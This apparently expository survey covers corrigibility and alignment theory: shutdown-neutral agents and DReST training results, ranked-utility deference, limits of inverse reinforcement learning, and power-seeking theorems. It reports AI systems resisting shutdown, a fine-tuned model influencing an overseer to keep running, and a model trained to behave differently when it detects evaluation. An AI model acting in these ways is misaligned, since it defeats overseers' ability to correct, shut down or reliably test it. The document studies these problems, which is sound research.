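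Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of running for another step and making 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now and has a 90% chance of making 2 at the next step. Resisting produces 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so an agent that maximises the expected total resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each number of steps it could run. Allowing gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 rather than 2 if it runs for two. It therefore allows shutdown, even though nobody wanted it to have this goal.

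Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when resisting is costly in this sense, provided it never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Resisting usually is costly, since it uses time and energy. But there are exceptions:

- The agent may block shutdown by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory on top of the button.
- It may treat surviving after it resisted as evidence of its own power. If it then expects 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2, resisting is no longer worse at every length, and neutrality does not settle the choice.
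- It may arrange in advance for a machine to block shutdown if a coin lands heads, so that long runs coincide with good luck. Soares and colleagues' corrected agent had a similar fault.

Thornley argues that these cases are rare or easy to notice, because a neutral agent will not give up anything extra to hide what it does. This is a judgment about likely situations, not part of the proof.

### Training for neutrality

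Ordinary training does not reward an agent for choosing at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes a reward function that does, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same environment many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. On run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

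where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose λ = 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent's first two runs were short. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.8¹ = 0.8 for a short run and 0.8⁻¹ = 1.25 for a long one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability. Because of the division by m, an agent that collects all the coins it can earns no more from a long run with many coins than from a short run with few. Any policy that maximises the total reward over two or more runs is therefore both fully neutral and as effective as possible at each length.

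Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether agents trained in this way behave similarly in new environments. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. Usefulness measures the share of the available coins that the agent collects, relative to the best possible run of the same length. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for a fair coin toss. A 79-to-21 split scores about 0.74. Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and report these averages over five training runs, on grids that the agents had not seen:

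| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

In another experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was fine-tuned and given chances to influence a human overseer so that it could run for longer. It took these chances in 91% of 100 test prompts after ordinary training and in 47% after DReST.

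A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a more direct test of neutrality on two larger models. In one prompt, the model is writing a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later, with a speech that scores 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for both shutdown times, so a neutral model would decline.

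| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before → after DReST | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on prompts like those in training | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.709 → 0.999 |
| Average probability of changing the shutdown time | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.418 → 0.227 |
| Prompts on which the model favoured changing it | 59.4% → 0.6% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

The training prompts offered only fixed lengths, so the models had to extend what they learned to a new kind of choice, as the theory predicts. But the agent in the theorem never accepts a lower score to change its shutdown time, whereas these models still gave that option a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also tended to avoid changing the time even when doing so left its score the same or improved it at every length. It may have partly learned a simpler rule of leaving the shutdown time unchanged.

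### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever running for longer would be useful. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a DReST agent chooses at random and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. DReST agents' higher usefulness scores on the grids therefore do not answer the objection. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

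Thornley's earlier argument partly answers this objection. The agent chooses at random only when it can determine for certain how long it runs before shutdown, as in training. In deployment the outcomes are uncertain, and with a few more conditions the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect the probability of shutdown at any given time. It can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 at the next step. It will also avoid being hit by a car, because only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown.

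Neutrality can still lead an agent to choose an option that earns much less on average. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it makes another $100. The chance that people shut it down first is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals.

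Thornley replies that any agent that is not fully aligned will sometimes make bad choices, but that people can at least shut this one down and retrain it to dislike theft. Retraining deals with harms that people notice and can reverse, so the drawback of neutrality is greatest where a single reckless act does lasting damage. Thorstad thinks developers should not accept this drawback until someone shows that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

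### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's agent violates indifference to attempted button manipulation, because it gets a reward for deferring. Its five utilities, in order of priority, are:

1. **Deference:** +1 if it waits for a person's approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for any expected change in whether the off-switch works.
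3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals are.
5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

Their weights, α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅, must be far enough apart that lower priorities combined cannot outweigh a higher one. For deference, the condition is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most it could gain in truthfulness, low impact and the task is 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and otherwise does the task as well as possible.

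This works only because the task utility has a limit. If the task could be worth 1,000 points, the same weights would fail. Benavoli and colleagues avoid the need for a limit by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of task success can outweigh it. They add that such a priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

Nayebi also allows for learning errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility, and let ε_ctrl be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the weights above and a smallest impact penalty of 0.5, C is about 3. If the agent plans perfectly and ε_model is 0.01, the failure probability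 is at most 12%. This accuracy is hard to achieve because the total utility can range from −216 to 125, and the error must be at most 0.01 in every possible situation, not just on average.

The bound becomes much weaker over several rounds. With discount factor γ, the bound for T rounds includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1). The theorem also requires the safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted maximum utilities. One of these margins is smaller than α₄, and the sum is larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. The bound therefore grows more than ninefold with each extra round, and after ten rounds the factor exceeds 400 million. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a long task. The theorem also covers only agents that discount the future steeply, valuing a reward one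 round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

Both theorems assume an agent that already maximises the five utilities, or comes close. Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the utilities accurately, but accurate estimates do not guarantee that the trained agent pursues those utilities. An agent that obeyed during training and pursued something else afterwards would have a large ε_ctrl, which could push the bound above 100%. The agent must also pass its utilities on to any agents it creates. If an attacker overwrites the utilities, no algorithm can decide in general whether the altered agent is safe.

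### What the proofs leave to training

Safe interruptibility comes closest to covering training because it is a result about learning algorithms. The proof applies to Q-learning and the modified Sarsa, but not to PPO or A2C, which learn from the actions the agent actually took.

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences and that it remains uncertain what those preferences are. Developers would have to train both properties into a robot. A robot without the first would have no reason to treat a shutdown command as useful information.

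The DReST theorem describes the policies that maximise the training reward, but not what an agent will do in situations it never met in training. Thornley argues that POST should carry over to new situations more reliably than obedience or good values, because the rule is simple and because trainers can see how long a run lasted, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong thing. By contrast, whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent that keeps running because its user is satisfied is not resisting. Thornley adds that developers would need to get only POST right at the first attempt, because they could shut down and retrain an agent whose other preferences turned out bad.

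Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether POST generalises better than the alternatives. So far, their language models have chosen between labelled options, with the length of each run or the chances of shutdown given in the prompt. A deployed agent would have to estimate those chances itself and recognise which of its actions affect them.

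## When behaviour reveals values and when it cannot

The robot in the off-switch game expects to learn what a person wants from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to make that inference. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward function behind it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that the same policy can be optimal for a large set of reward functions.

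### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's theorem gives a test for whether a reward function fits a policy. In each state, compare the action the agent takes with every alternative, assuming that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. The reward function fits if no alternative is worth more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the test as

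(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy.

The courier robot from the first section can collect one parcel now, or walk to a depot and collect another one step later. If γ = 0.9 and the robot walks to the depot, an observer learns only that 0.9 times the depot parcel's value is at least the nearer parcel's value. The near and depot parcels could be worth 1 and 3, 1 and 300, or −5 and 0. They could also both be worth 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because all policies then earn the same total reward.

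Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

The rest of the ambiguity arises because one environment tests only some of the agent's preferences. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on a shortest route. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must value y.

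### Splitting behaviour into aims and competence

Ng and Russell assume that the agent acts optimally, but people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. The observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and tries to split it into a reward function and a "planner". The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including skill, bias and error.

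They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

Suppose a beginner at chess keeps losing. Each of these readings fits every move the beginner would ever make:

| Reading | What the beginner wants | How the beginner chooses | What a helper should do |
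|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To win | Tries to win but overlooks threats | Point out the threats |
| Fully rational | To make exactly these moves | Picks the move with the highest reward | Leave the beginner alone |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly these moves | Picks the move with the lowest reward | Prevent these moves |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward | Anything |
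| Reversed | To lose | Plays like someone who wants to win but overlooks threats | Suggest worse moves |

The fully rational reading gives a reward of 1 to each move the beginner makes and 0 to every other move. The anti-rational reading reverses both that reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out, so the predicted moves stay the same. The last row reverses the sensible reading in the same way.

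Watching more games cannot distinguish these interpretations, because they predict the same move in every position. Moving the walls of a maze would not help either, since the policy already specifies the behaviour in every maze.

The theorem does not matter to an observer who only wants to predict the beginner's moves, but a helper needs to know which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a bound by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on how badly a helper who cannot tell might do. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. For example, suppose a driver must turn left or right, and the passenger values one turn at 1 and the other at −1. A wrong guess falls 2 points short of the best outcome. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, which is 1 point short whichever turn the passenger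 wants.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy.
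2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to become a program for the fully rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair.
3. Each of these three pairs is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the additions take 500 bits in total, each of the three takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the additions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Changing the measure of complexity does not obviously help. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only complicated planners favours the fully rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the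 result still holds when the measure includes a program's running time, provided that planners can read the reward function's code.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the other three. If so, a preference for simplicity would pick a wrong answer. Their argument is informal. A sensible pair has to record how strong each of a person's biases is, and nothing simple predicts these strengths. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

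The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both parts of a pair takes only a short addition, so "wants to win and plays badly" and "wants to lose and so plays badly" are about equally simple, and a helper that cannot tell them apart is of little use.

### A choice made 73% of the time

In practice, researchers get around the theorem by assuming a planner. A common assumption is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. For two options A and B with values v_A and v_B, the rule is

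ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β(v_A − v_B).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β they almost always pick the better option.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, so the difference in value is 1/β:

| β | v_A − v_B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers A, and chooses carelessly |
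| 10 | 0.1 | Prefers A slightly, and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers B, and tends to choose the worse option |

Watching the same choice a million times would measure the 73% more exactly but would not reveal β.

If a person is equally careful about everything, mistaking a β of 10 for a β of 1 multiplies every inferred value by ten, which only changes the units. But if the same person also picks C over D 73% of the time when tired, with a β of 1, the preference for C is ten times as strong as the preference for A. An observer who assumes a single β will think the two are equally strong. Mistaking a β of −1 for a β of 1 is worse, because it reverses every inferred preference.

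### What several environments reveal

Once an observer has assumed a planner, several theorems show how to recover the reward function by watching the agent in more than one situation. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state it reaches, and that the observer can decide which action leads where. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The observer offers the agent choices between pairs of states and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until one state is left. This is the best state. A second tournament finds the worst.
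2. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. If this happens at a 30% chance of the worst state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

The procedure needs few environments because the observer can test many states in each one. With 100 states, the two tournaments take seven rounds each, and seven more rounds of adjusting the odds bring the error below 0.01, for a total of 21 environments. The number of environments grows in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Unless the agent is indifferent between all states, the only ambiguity left is the harmless choice of zero point and unit.

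Few observers can rearrange the world like this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze, in which one square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best of the many estimates they tried was wrong by more than 5 points at its worst square. They prove that an observer who repeatedly chooses the maze expected to rule out the most reward functions comes close to the best possible plan.

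In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) replace the optimal agent with one that follows the softmax rule and takes future rewards into account. Even if the observer knows both β and the discount factor, as well as how the environment works, one policy is not enough to determine the rewards. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers, the long-run values of the states, could be anything.

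A choice reflects both what a person enjoys now and what they expect later. Suppose a student with a β of 1 either studies or watches television each evening, and studying brings a benefit F one step later. If the student's discount factor is 0.9, the log-odds of studying are D + 0.9F, where D is how much more pleasant studying is than television. A student who studies on 73% of evenings has D + 0.9F = 1. Studying could be 1 point more pleasant than television and bring no later benefit, or it could be 3.5 points less pleasant and bring a benefit of 5.

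Observing another student with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 makes it possible to work out D and F. If this student studies on 27% of evenings, then D + 0.5F = −1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4F = 2, so F is 5 and D is −3.5. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or environments, their policies determine the rewards up to an added constant, provided that the differences affect their choices in a sufficiently varied way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates that condition in a form that is easier to check.

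Observing a single agent can be enough to infer its rewards if the agent has a deadline. On the last step, only the immediate reward and a known final payoff matter, so comparing the agent's late choices with its early ones separates present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions, including that the reward function stays the same over time.

These methods also need accurate measurements. If the second student's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds would change the estimate of F by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 points. Two real students also rarely have the same rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier theorems all assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. A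 person breaks that assumption if they would wait an extra day for a larger prize when the smaller one is a year away, but not when the smaller one is available today.

### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1.

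If the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, however small the error, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The theorem holds whether the observer assumes that people act optimally or that they follow the softmax model.

For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.91 can give up 90 points now to get 100 points at the next step. The deal is worth −90 + 0.91 × 100 = 1 point, so with a β of 1 the person accepts it 73% of the time. An observer who knows both rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would value the deal at 0. To explain the 73%, the observer must conclude that the person gets 1 point of pleasure from something else about the deal, such as signing the contract. If the stakes were a hundred times larger, this imaginary pleasure would be worth 100 points.

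The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. A ticket that costs 10 points and has a 10% chance of winning 100 breaks even on average, but with an 11% chance it gains 1 point. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in these probabilities, however small, can also mislead the observer by 0.5 or more. But a wrong value of β does no harm in their setting, where β is positive and the same for every choice.

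Errors in measuring behaviour matter too, because people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, someone who likes A better by 0.01 points picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who likes B better by 0.01 points picks A 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward.

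These are worst-case theorems, so they rule out a guarantee but do not show that a typical inference is badly wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results. In the deal example, an observer who already knew that nobody enjoys signing contracts would correct the discount factor instead. But the restriction must not exclude the person's true reward function, and the observer cannot check this from behaviour alone.

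A more accurate model of the person would also help. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to get one: adding known human biases by hand and learning the model from data. If the model is learned from the same behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again unless the observer adds some further assumption. Adding biases by hand requires numbers that researchers do not have. Skalse and Abate note, for instance, that published estimates of how fast people discount future rewards vary widely.

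### Inferring the aims of an AI

Developers face a similar problem when they test whether an AI system is aligned. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two sets of aims normatively indistinguishable if they lead to the same observations in every test. The paper's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluators see the system's behaviour in only finitely many interactions.
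2. The system's behaviour may depend on clues that it is being tested.
3. Some pair of possible systems behaves identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

Given these assumptions, no score or statistic from the tests can distinguish those two systems. The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, since identical behaviour produces identical data, and the proof would hold even without the clues. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility.

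If a system cannot recognise tests and evaluators draw them at random from real use, 1,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. If the system can recognise tests, the same result is little evidence of how it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real layouts do. A robust agent always avoids the lava, a fragile one needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous short cut whenever there are few guardrails. All three would pass the tests. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This shows that ordinary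 training can produce such a model, but not that it often does so by accident. There is some evidence that it does happen by accident. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

A positive result is possible when a system has few clues about whether it is being tested. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, and let I be the information, in nats, that its surroundings give it about which one it is in. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If the surroundings made the system certain, I would be about 0.69. If they reveal only 0.005 nats, the difference is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. That would still allow a rare and disastrous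 action, and some real situations, such as control of a power grid, are hard to imitate this closely.

The two impossibility theorems concern different gaps in knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do and still cannot determine what the person wants. Santos-Grueiro's evaluators do not know what the system would do outside the tests. For an AI system, the second gap is usually more serious, because if a system would behave well in every situation, its operators can tolerate not knowing whether it is rational with good aims or anti-rational with bad ones.

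Developers can also study an AI in ways that nobody can study a person. They can run copies of it in thousands of artificial environments, which brings them close to Amin and Singh's powerful observer, although the results on identifying rewards assume that the agent does not behave differently because someone is watching. They can also examine its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She bets against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he holds the winning pair. She makes the same bet in both cases, even though her aims are opposite. If Alice were a program, developers could read the code to see whether it calculated her chances from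 the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

Reading the code works only if the reader knows what its parts stand for. A neural network has no labels such as "chance of winning", and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a given internal feature reflects dependable alignment rather than a habit limited to tests. Even a checker with complete access would face a limit on computation, as in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), where the checker knows the rules and can read all of the code.

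### Whether shared assumptions are enough

People infer what others want all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Nobody watching the chess beginner seriously wonders whether they are trying to lose. A natural objection is that an AI could make the same inferences, so the theorem has little practical importance.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the first part of this reply. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Their theorem shows only that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. Developers could build some into an AI, or train it on people's judgments about one another. They could also ask people what they want, but communicating many values takes effort, and treating the answers as evidence assumes that people are mostly honest and understand their own values. Debate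 and amplification avoid the problem by treating a person's judgment as an oracle, without trying to explain it in terms of values.

The reply is strongest for everyday cases, such as wanting to win a game or avoid injury, where almost everyone makes the same assumptions. It is weaker where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A system trained on such judgments would have to choose between conflicting ones.

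Skalse and Abate's results raise a separate difficulty because they apply even when the assumptions are nearly right. People can tolerate rough guesses about each other because they usually act on them cautiously and find out when they are wrong. A system that pursues an inferred reward function as far as it can, without correction, has much less room for error.

An AI may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with people rationally buying products they now want and with people whose values are unchanged but whose judgment the advertisements have overridden. Großmann adds that widespread use of AI may gradually shift social norms, including how much independence people are willing to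 give AI systems. Shared assumptions about advertising can help with the first case, but people have little experience from which to form assumptions about the second.

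## What the power-seeking theorems prove

It may be possible to predict part of what an agent will do without knowing what it values. For example, a traveller will probably want money and a working phone, whatever the destination. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied this reasoning to AI. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as "power".

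Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as making paperclips. If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, and developers cannot be sure which goal they have trained into a system, a very capable system might compete with people for control. Thornley's first theorem shows only what an agent will do if it prefers to keep running. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to count how many possible agents have that preference.

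### Swapping rewards

The best-known count is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take a Markov decision process without its reward function and count how many reward functions would make each action optimal.

In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or continue and then choose among n other end states. It stays in its chosen state forever and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters. The argument has four steps:

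1. Take any reward function that gives shutdown the highest reward.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other end states. That state is now the best, so the agent continues.
3. Do the same with each of the other end states. This produces n new reward functions, which all differ because each has a different best state.
4. Reversing a swap recovers the original function, so two functions that favour shutdown never produce the same new one. Among all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards, at least n therefore favour continuing for each one that favours shutdown.

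There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to shutdown and two other end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, and the agent continues in the other four. If shutdown and n other end states are all equally likely to have the highest reward, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 10% with nine other end states and 0.1% with 999.

The general theorem covers environments in which the agent may also move around a cycle of states forever. It requires a symmetry in which the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the same pattern but relabelled states. At least as many arrangements of any reward function then favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player. Death leads to a single "game over" state and survival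 to thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost.

The result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the discount factor is 0, the agent compares only the reward for shutdown with the reward for the next state on the way to the other end states. Each is equally likely to be higher, so the agent shuts down half the time, however many end states it could reach later. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for average reward and leave discount factors just below 1 to future work. They also prove a theorem that holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

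### Why more options do not always win

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The highest of k such numbers is k/(k + 1) on average, so a state that leads to one end state has a power of 1/2, one that leads to two has 2/3, and one that leads to three has 3/4.

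An action that leads to a more powerful state is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3. Similarly, a traveller might be able to reach any of three towns through a distant station, or two of them by a quicker road. The station keeps more options open, but if each town is equally likely to be the traveller's favourite, it is worth the detour only a third of the time.

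Turner had already qualified an early version of the results in the forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, calling one of the links between power and instrumental convergence "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable. The later theorems avoid this problem by relying on symmetries in the environment.

### Agents that are not optimal

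Trained agents rarely find the best possible policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. By the same counting argument, at least n times as many arrangements lead to B as to A.

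Many procedures meet this condition. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest reward meets it, because swapping two rewards can change which outcome has the lowest reward. A program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only if the number is 1 also meets it. A program that shuts down regardless of the number it reads does not.

The tendency also depends on whether the setting rewards actions or outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down a ladder avoids death. If the setting rewards each action, climbing down has the highest reward in only a fifth of the arrangements, so the player dies under most settings. If it rewards each later outcome, the player survives under most settings, because far more outcomes are available to a living player. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over outcomes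 more useful and more worrying.

An agent must also be skilled enough to reach the alternatives. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. A better explorer can reach both the key in the first room and a sword in another. If it stays in the first room for the key, the key must carry the higher reward, so swapping the two rewards sends it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, because developers want to point them at many different tasks, and that the resulting agents will therefore seek power more often.

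They note in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals, and that Turner argued separately in 2022 that it need not describe them. If Turner is right, counting reward functions does not directly count the goals that agents end up with.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They call these the "training-compatible goal set" and illustrate it with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

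Suppose a trained agent enters a new state in which it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. The rewards for the states it can now reach did not affect its training, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once, with the reward for a state it can visit repeatedly.

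This swap makes the agent continue if its discounted visits to the repeatable state add up to more than one. For example, if the agent arrives on the third step and stays there, the total is γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine states give at least 90%.

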